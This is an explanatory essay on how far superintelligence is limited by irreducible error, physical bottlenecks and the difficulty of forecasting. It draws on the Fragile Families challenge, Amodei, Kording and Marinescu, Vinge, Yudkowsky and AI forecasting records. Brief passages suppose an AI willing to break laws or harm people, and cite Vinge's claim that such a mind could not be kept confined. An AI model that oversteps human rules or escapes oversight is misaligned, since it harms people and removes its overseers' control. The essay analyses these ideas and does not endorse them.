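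Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well anyone could predict people's lives, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used the Fragile Families study, which has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around the year 2000. The researchers gave competing teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables about each family from the child's birth to the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

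- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship the household faced, such as unpaid bills
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families and could use any method. The organisers then scored 160 teams on families whose outcomes they had kept secret. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method the team used.

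The results fit the idea that much of the error was irreducible, but they can't prove it. The challenge tested the methods available in 2017. The teams also had data on only 2,121 families to learn from, far fewer than the number of variables, which makes it easy to mistake coincidences for patterns. A modern system already trained on a lot of information about families from other sources might do better. How much better is unknown, because the score alone doesn't show how much of the error was irreducible and how much came from imperfect learning.

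Some of the researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and reported the results in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about election forecasts depends on a similar assumption.

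A superintelligence could make better predictions by collecting better data, since error is irreducible only relative to what the forecaster knows. As a commenter in the pinball thread explains, a person calling heads or tails can only guess, but a robot with a high-speed camera could work out how the coin will land. Bank records or daily messages might reveal things about a family that surveys missed. The commenter also notes that a program can become superhuman at Go even if it can't predict who will win games between human professionals.

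But some information is permanently lost. The Greek playwright Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, and only seven survive complete. Scholars may still find some of the others on old scraps of papyrus, but if every copy of a play has rotted away, no amount of thinking will recover its exact words. Other information doesn't exist yet. Records made when a child was nine couldn't include a car accident at 14, and a machine couldn't learn about the accident until it happened.

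## How far would experiments, machines and institutions hold it back?

A mind that knew exactly which experiment to run would still have to wait for the result. Experiments, machines and official permission are common bottlenecks, meaning inputs other than thinking that limit how fast a task can be done. People can often ease a bottleneck by spending money, building something or changing a rule, whereas the limits set by chaos and lost information are permanent. People disagree about how much bottlenecks would slow a superintelligence down, and for how long.

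### Amodei's five limiting factors

The marginal return to an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings while everything else stays the same. Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence in this way. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help once it has run out of planes. Similarly, extra intelligence may help a lot with one task and hardly at all with another. He lists five factors that limit how much it helps:

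- The speed of the outside world. A company that tests a drug against ageing has to wait for its patients to age. Amodei admits that scientists could double the human lifespan within ten years and not yet know they had done it.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
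- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, such as three stars that orbit one another.
- Constraints from humans. Concorde could fly at twice the speed of sound, but in 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land.
- Physical laws. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there in real time.

The fourth factor restrains an AI only if the AI respects it. Amodei assumes that a well-designed AI would not want to break laws or harm people, but an AI willing to do either would have more options.

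In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) uses the Manhattan Project to show how much can depend on things other than intelligence. The physicists at Los Alamos were among the cleverest people alive, but their laboratory accounted for only 4 per cent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80 per cent went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by "only scientists".

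These figures show where the money went, but they don't measure how much difference greater intelligence would have made. The project's engineers tried to enrich uranium in centrifuges and gave up. Modern centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, one of the methods the project used instead. Cleverer engineers might therefore have managed with a much smaller plant, but they would still have had to build it.

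### A model in which intelligence saturates

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn this idea into an economic model. Their paper, which the Brookings Institution published, divides the economy into work that needs a physical presence and work that a person or computer could do remotely. Total output is

$$Y = \big[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}$$

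- $Y$ is output.
- $P$ is the physical input, such as the work of builders, nurses and machine tools.
- $I$ is the intelligence input, such as design, planning and analysis.
- $\tau$ is the weight of the physical input, between 0 and 1.
- $\rho$ determines how easily one input can replace the other. It is below 1 and can be negative.

Economists usually describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which here equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). An elasticity of zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A high elasticity means either input can largely replace the other.

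Suppose the weights are equal and the elasticity is one half, so that *ρ* is −1. The formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/P + 1/I}$$

If intelligence and physical capacity both start at 1, output is also 1. If intelligence rises to 10 and physical capacity stays the same, output rises to 2/1.1, or about 1.8. If intelligence rises to 1,000, output is 2/1.001, or just under 2, and no further increase in intelligence can raise it past 2.

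The table shows how the result changes with the elasticity, again with equal weights and fixed physical capacity.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

When the elasticity is below 1, the benefits of intelligence level off, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player, who would still miss some balls even with an infinitely clever brain, because arms can only move so fast.

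Nobody has measured the elasticity that matters most here. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, which comes from estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing. The weights are also uncertain. In their main simulations, the physical input has a weight of 0.2 instead of one half. With an elasticity of 0.6, that raises the ceiling from 2.8 times the starting output to about 11 times. An economy 11 times as productive would be very different from today's, so intelligence could transform the world even if its effect on output eventually levels off.

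As evidence of saturation, Kording and Marinescu point out that computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even while computing power doubled every two years. This fits their model, but thinking could also have been the bottleneck, because until recently computers did only a small part of it in most jobs and people did the rest.

Estimates of how much a shortage of computers would hold back AI research can depend heavily on how computing power is measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI companies. When it counts total research computing power, the elasticity of substitution is about 2.6, so a shortage of computers wouldn't hold back a large population of artificial researchers for long. When it instead counts how many experiments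 that power could run on models as large as the best current ones, the estimate is −0.1, effectively zero, so more researchers would achieve almost nothing without more computers. The paper warns that both estimates rest on simplifying assumptions.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that human judgement and data could also become bottlenecks in AI research. If computing power grows much faster than the number of people who are good at choosing research questions, each extra computer will contribute less.

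### Do discoveries get harder?

Even without a shortage of equipment, research may bring smaller returns as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers. The number of transistors that fit on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

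"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity had fallen in almost every area it examined. The decline was about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and similar for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth fell by less than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

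Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady percentage growth is a strange standard for judging whether research has become harder. Chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling will add over 30 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first one did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, each will add nearly two million times as many transistors as a researcher did in the early 1970s. Whether research has become harder depends on whether we count ratios or differences, as does the size of the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

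*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts ideas more directly, using 45 years of patents from American firms. Patents per unit of research spending have not fallen, but average growth among firms has fallen after allowing for their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates the difference with seeds. Plant breeders could keep inventing better varieties, but crop yields would stagnate if farmers didn't buy them.

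A patent today might contain a smaller idea than one from 1977. Asterisk replies that firms also produce three times as many breakthrough patents for each dollar of research. A breakthrough patent is one whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. This is better evidence than a count of all patents, though it measures influence on later patents, not usefulness to anyone besides inventors.

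A superintelligence that could do thousands of times as much research might still make rapid progress even if ideas are getting harder to find. But if the main problem is that good ideas spread slowly, producing more of them would mostly add to the number waiting to be adopted, unless the superintelligence could also persuade firms to adopt them.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Factories and laboratories also depend on tacit knowledge, skills that people can't fully put into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that nobody had succeeded from published papers alone. Every group with a working laser had been in contact with people who had already built one.

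Sometimes even the people who run a process don't know what makes it work. In the 2000s, the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. Few records remained, and most of the people who had made it were gone. Engineers followed the old method as closely as they could, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the original workers had unknowingly relied on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that the modern cleaning process removed it.

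A machine with all the surviving documents would probably have made the same mistake at first. It might have found the cause sooner, because better reasoning helps with that kind of detective work. The problem is harder when the knowledge is spread across a whole workforce, as it is at Zeiss, because a machine would have to find many such details.

### Fewer, better and simultaneous experiments

A better mind could learn more from each experiment. Suppose one of 1,024 ingredients is contaminated, and it takes a month to test whether a mixture contains it. Testing one ingredient at a time could take 85 years. A cleverer researcher would number the ingredients from 0 to 1,023 and write each number as ten binary digits. The first mixture would contain every ingredient whose first digit is 1, the second every ingredient whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results would give the ten digits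 of the contaminated ingredient's number.

The researcher can test all ten mixtures at once, so the answer arrives after a month. No plan could avoid that wait, or guarantee an answer with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations. Real experiments are rarely this tidy, since results can be misleading and researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment.

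Amodei bases his forecast for biology on a similar distinction. He thinks AI could run a huge number of experiments in parallel, but that each line of research needs a certain number of successive rounds. He is therefore open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Sample-size calculations support this. Suppose half the patients with a disease survive without treatment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a drug that raises survival to 55 per cent, researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group. For a drug that raises it to 80 per cent, they need about 40. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs could therefore test them in much smaller trials.

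Covid vaccines show that trials can be fast but still take far longer than design. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Amodei thinks approval should have taken about two months. Even then, most of the time would have gone on testing and very little on design.

Larger trials can be faster too, but only up to a point. Suppose researchers need to observe 200 deaths to tell whether a drug against ageing works, and 2 per cent of participants die each year. A trial would take about ten years with 1,000 people, one year with 10,000 and five weeks with 100,000. But a drug that prevents slow damage would prevent little of it in five weeks, so the largest trial would probably find nothing. Researchers would need an early sign of ageing, such as a blood test that reliably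 predicts how long people will live. Amodei suggests such a sign may be the most important thing missing. Stored blood from people whose later health is already on record could help researchers look for it without another long wait.

Simulation can replace some experiments, as AlphaFold does for many protein structures. Drug researchers can use a predicted structure to look for places where a drug might attach. But they can't learn from it whether blocking that protein would help a patient, or whether the drug would damage the liver. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, usually because they don't work well enough or aren't safe. AlphaFold sped up an early stage of drug development but has changed the human trials little.

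Mukunda mentions Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that speeding up one stage of a process can't save more time than that stage took. If finding a protein's shape takes one year of a ten-year project, doing it instantly shortens the project by only a tenth. But better simulations could also help researchers choose which drugs to test. If half the drugs in trials succeeded instead of a tenth, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments, even if no trial ran faster.

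The Wright brothers got round a bottleneck by testing as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda contrasts them with Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful, but whose aircraft crashed into the Potomac River in 1903. Mukunda presents this as evidence that feedback matters more than brilliance. It also shows that a good idea can make feedback much easier to get, since the wind tunnel let the brothers try a new wing without building and flying another aircraft.

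### Could it build what it lacks?

The ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's model applies only while physical capacity stays fixed. If physical capacity and intelligence both rise tenfold, so does output. They expect physical capacity to grow slowly. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline has been slowing. The price of a given AI task, by contrast, has been halving about every six months.

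A reader of Kording's essay replied that robots may be limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. If so, better AI would improve robots almost as fast as it improved everything else. This is plausible for many jobs, since surgeons already use robotic arms for delicate operations, with a person supplying the intelligence. But somebody would still have to manufacture the robots in enormous numbers. AI itself also depends on manufacturing, which is why *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) counts computers as physical capital along with robots.

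A determined government can build factories quickly. The Manhattan Project started building its main uranium and plutonium plants in 1943, and both materials were in bombs by the summer of 1945. Mukunda is right that an advantage in thinking can't produce a power grid overnight, but two years is a short delay if the advantage is large and nobody interferes.

Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to hold AI back heavily at first. He thinks AI will then find ways around them, though never entirely. For example, it could develop tests on cells that replace slower ones on animals, or help to reform the rules for clinical trials. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because those factors will still limit what the better AI can do.

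Some critics think he still underestimates what AI could achieve. They object that he seems to imagine machines only a little cleverer than the best humans for five to ten years, without explaining why progress would stop there. One of them predicted that if AI surpassed top experts in 2027 and whoever was in control went as fast as possible, energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. That would be roughly a million times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so most of the equipment would have to be in space. Even Armstrong and Sandberg's very optimistic plan for taking Mercury apart allows 31 years.

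The critics' better argument doesn't depend on this forecast. A superintelligence could put more thought into a single bottleneck than humanity has put into any subject, and it is hard to rule out that it would find a workaround. The Wrights' wind tunnel and modern centrifuges are both workarounds that better-funded people had missed or abandoned. But even a good workaround can have its own bottlenecks, as centrifuges did when engineers needed years of building and testing to make them work well.

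## Can a lesser mind predict what a greater one would do?

People who expect a superintelligence to get around bottlenecks usually can't say how. They answer that nobody could, because a smarter mind would think of things we haven't. But if that is true, it also makes any claim to know what such a mind would achieve harder to justify.

### Vinge's wall

In 1966 Vernor Vinge published a story about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence. He wanted to write a sequel about the first human with the same advantage, and he once tried to write a similar story. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

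Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that this difficulty applies to the real future. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of an action before trying it. Vinge expected machines that do this even faster to bring an equally large change, after which "our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now even empires within the solar system seemed to lie beyond the wall.

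He thought most speculation was about what he called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast. Strong superhumanity, which corresponds to Bostrom's quality superintelligence, was much harder to describe, but he thought it was the better guide to what would follow.

Vinge himself evidently thought that some things about a greater mind were predictable. He predicted that strongly superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He also argued that people could not keep such a mind confined. He may be wrong about any of this.

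### Losing to Deep Blue

Yudkowsky argues that we can predict something about the outcome of an abler agent's actions even when we can't predict the actions themselves. He calls this Vingean uncertainty. His example, on the reference site Arbital, is the chess computer Deep Blue. If you could always predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it does by making those moves. To build a machine that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to foresee its moves unaided. They still knew that it would try to win and would probably succeed.

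The result of a game can be far easier to predict than the moves. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 1,200-point lead has an expected score of 0.999 per game, so the weaker player can be almost certain of the result. Suppose the weaker player can also guess each of the winner's moves correctly half the time. The chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game is then ½ to the 40th power, or about one in a trillion. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess initially found its move in only 13 of 52 puzzles, but they wouldn't have expected to beat it.

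Yudkowsky adds a second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random with the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. If you think Deep Blue has a 30 per cent chance of moving its knight, RandomBlue moves its knight 30 per cent of the time. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect to do much better against RandomBlue. A strange move from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So you can know something about the result that your forecast of the moves leaves out. This is possible only because you can't calculate where every sequence of moves leads.

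A lesser mind can sometimes predict a greater one's moves. In noughts and crosses a superintelligence could play no better than a careful child, because people already know the best moves. Anyone can also find out what a chess program will do by running a copy of it, which is why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* specifies that its programmers can't predict its moves "without machine aid".

### What the losing player knows

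Deep Blue's opponent can predict the result because they know the program's goal and the rules, and have seen its past games. People trying to predict a superintelligence have much less information.

Yudkowsky argues that a lesser mind could predict some of what a greater one would do even without knowing its goal. He imagines finding a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, whatever they used it for. Similarly, we might expect a superintelligence to seek energy and computing power, because they help with almost any goal. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us whether a superintelligence would cure cancer or settle another galaxy. Those forecasts also depend on whether the superintelligence, or whoever controls it, wants to do these things.

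Not knowing the rules is a bigger problem. A chess player knows every legal move and what counts as winning, but nobody has a complete list of what chemistry or politics allows. Some goals may have no winning strategy. *Playing in the dark* argues that certain political conflicts are contests over legitimacy and obligation that no planner, however clever, could solve. It gives the example of Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, and the brilliant young analysts he recruited, who reasoned carefully about the Vietnam War at every step and still produced a catastrophe. They also had no reliable way to measure progress. A much abler adviser might have realised early that the war was not worth fighting, which would have saved a great many lives without finding a way to win.

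A superintelligence has no past games to judge it by. It would by definition think better than people, but we can't infer from the definition what it would achieve in the world. Past results are also a reliable guide only when they come from similar conditions. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record against strong players, then lost repeatedly to an amateur who had learned an unusual strategy.

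So Vingean uncertainty gives some support to the power claim, provided that the goal is achievable, but it supports only part of the content claim. A cure for Alzheimer's disease is an outcome, and someone could predict it without knowing how the cure would work. Molecular manufacturing is mostly a means to other things, and a superintelligence might ignore Drexler's dry factories because it had found something better. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives us least reason to trust predictions that list particular technologies.

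### Why detailed stories are convincing

Someone who wants to make an achievement believable will often describe how it could happen. Suppose a superintelligence identifies a cause of Alzheimer's disease, designs a drug that blocks it, gets the drug into the brain, avoids serious side effects, shows in a trial that patients benefit, wins approval, and gets factories to produce enough for everyone. Each of these seven steps might have an 80 per cent chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole story comes true is

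$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21$$

or about 21 per cent. The result depends heavily on how likely each step is.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all seven |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 93 per cent |

Adding a step to a story often makes it seem more likely, though it can't actually make it more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely in 1983, and the average answer was 0.14 per cent. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average answer was 0.47 per cent,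 more than three times as high, even though every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely the break would be if the invasion happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. The invasion provides a reason for the break, which makes the story coherent.

Yudkowsky describes the same experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy* and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. The question also applies to some of his own work, since his story of physicists who decode an alien film has many steps.

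People make this mistake less often when they count cases. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Nearly two-thirds gave the second group the higher figure, although it can't be larger than the first. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only a quarter made this mistake. Someone reading about a superintelligence could similarly imagine 100 futures that contain one and estimate how many would include each step.

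### Many routes to one outcome

The same outcome may be reachable in several ways, so doubts about one of them don't refute the general claim. If five independent approaches to Alzheimer's each had a 21 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69 per cent. A critic could be right that each approach is unlikely to work and still be wrong to expect all five to fail.

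The approaches might not be independent, though. Perhaps none of them can help unless doctors detect the disease years before symptoms appear. If there is a 40 per cent chance that doctors will learn to do this, the overall chance of success can't exceed 40 per cent, however many drugs the machine designs.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares lists many things that would have to go right for humanity to survive very capable AI. He concludes that disaster could happen in many ways, and puts its probability above 90 per cent. He also addresses the objection that his argument may commit the "multiple-stage fallacy", which he had himself warned against. The fallacy is to divide an event, in this case survival, into many stages, give each a middling probability, and multiply until the event looks nearly impossible. Soares accepts that his conditions are partly linked,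 since a good enough technical solution would make some of the others unnecessary.

*AI doom is not only disjunctive* replies that describing an event as a chain of steps or a choice of routes doesn't establish how likely it is. An event that requires ten steps, each with a 99 per cent chance, is still about 90 per cent likely, while one that could happen by any of ten independent routes, each with a 1 per cent chance, is only about 10 per cent likely. The result depends on the individual probabilities, and Soares and his critic disagree about those.

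*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* applies the idea to ability. A machine that could do science might overtake people through speed, mathematical skill or the ability to run on more hardware, and it would stay at the human level only if every one of these advantages failed. This is a good argument that machines will overtake people at scientific thinking. It is less convincing about power, because a scientist that was faster, more skilled or copied a million times would still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish.

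### Can anyone test the claim that it would find a way?

Suppose a sceptic points out that drug trials take years, and a supporter answers that a superintelligence would find a way to avoid them. The sceptic could name another obstacle and get the same answer. No result could count against the supporter, because no superintelligence exists and any weaker machine that failed might not have been clever enough. A sceptic who says there will always be some bottleneck can't be refuted either, because they can always suggest another one.

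Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, define a prediction as something that constrains what we expect of the future. By that standard, a claim compatible with every possible result predicts nothing. They acknowledge that evidence is scarce when a forecast concerns a machine nobody has built or knows how to build. They advise extracting whatever part of a claim people could check, even if it is weaker than the original. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because no machine could recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with the prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI, which programmers will have to deal with.

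Testing the claim that "it would find a way" would require choosing a goal, a limit on resources and a deadline in advance. Specialists could list 100 practical obstacles that they thought nobody could get around within a year, and each new AI system could then try to overcome them. The results would support the claim if the number of obstacles overcome kept rising as systems became more capable, and count against it if that number levelled off. Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts with a handicap, is already a similar test on a small scale.

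Forecasters can also make testable claims about the years before a superintelligence arrives. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names two tasks in each of five kinds of activity, including mathematics and video games. It gives AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20 per cent chance of managing the harder one. Vinge similarly said that if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because the design work would have become too complicated to automate. Processor clock speeds did level off around 2005, but computers kept getting more powerful because engineers put more processors to work at once.

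The untestable version can still be useful as a safety rule. People who protect a bank's computers assume that attackers will find any weakness, because being wrong would be expensive. They don't need to know how likely an attack is to succeed. But someone who adopts this rule for superintelligence has made a decision about safety, and hasn't shown that the machine would succeed.

### How well have people predicted AI?

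The record of AI forecasts is at least evidence about how far to trust the people who make them. AI researchers were too optimistic from the start. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and self-improvement. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines this proposal as one of five famous predictions. Good also expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and none was built.

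Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and 15 had already passed. About a third of the forecasts placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, soon enough to attract interest but late enough that the forecaster might have retired by then. The data gave little support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

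The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' forecasts look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had reached a forecast, as recording who was an expert. They agreed with her. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 per cent of people working specifically on human-level AI had put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers. The groups therefore differ, but this doesn't show which is right.

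Vinge gave unusually clear dates for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent three decades saying it was thirty years away. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, and 2030 is four years away. But he counted networks of computers and their users as a possible form of such intelligence, so people may never agree on whether it has arrived.

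More recent forecasters have often been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
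| Its score on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

One unlikely event proves little, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are more worrying, although they all came from the same general progress.

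These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

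### When the machine arrives but the effects don't

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions. Added across the years, 19 were completely right, nine partly right and seven wrong. The share that were completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as expected when each year of a story builds on the last. The grader spent only about an hour on the evaluation, and some predictions were as vague as "The hype is building".

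Kokotajlo predicted technology better than society, and if anything he underestimated AI. He came close when he predicted how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. Collier (2026) interviewed him about his other predictions in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then AI assistants that work on their own for long periods. He had also expected AI-written propaganda to flourish and Americans to split into separate versions of the internet by politics. That mostly didn't happen, though he thinks some of the propaganda may have gone unnoticed.

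Propaganda illustrates the difference between a capability and its effects. AI systems can now persuade people better than professional canvassers can, so the ability Kokotajlo feared has largely arrived, but public debate has changed much less than he expected. He suggests the reason lies not with AI but with technology companies, which became less interested in pushing political views.

He overestimated some effects and underestimated others. He expected many new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but they didn't. He also expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots by 2026, and he says the real number is in the billions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, well before the date in the story.

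Kokotajlo agrees that a complete story is far less likely to be true than a single claim. He writes stories anyway because working through the steps can expose a gap in a plausible idea, or show that an idea he had dismissed makes sense. That is a good reason to write them, but his success is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because in 2021 many people described the future of AI, and readers remember the story that predicted it well.

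His later scenario, AI 2027, has had nearly the opposite record so far. One of its graders wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that by February 2026 AI progress had been about 17 per cent slower than the scenario predicted, while AI companies' revenue had grown faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner instead overestimated revenue, predicting $100 billion a year by mid-2026, which *How did Leo do* calls his clearest miss. Individual enthusiasts also still overestimate capabilities. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2 per cent.

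Armstrong and Sotala offer a partial explanation for this mixed record. People can predict "grind", progress that comes from a lot of ordinary work and money, much better than they can predict insight. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of AI fit this distinction. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she expected software efficiency to grow by 30 per cent a year, and it grew by about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by less than four and the second by 243.

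Armstrong and Sotala use a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. They observe that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem.

The 2022 tournament offers little guidance on whose views about superintelligence to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how dangerous they thought the next century would be. The next batch of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.
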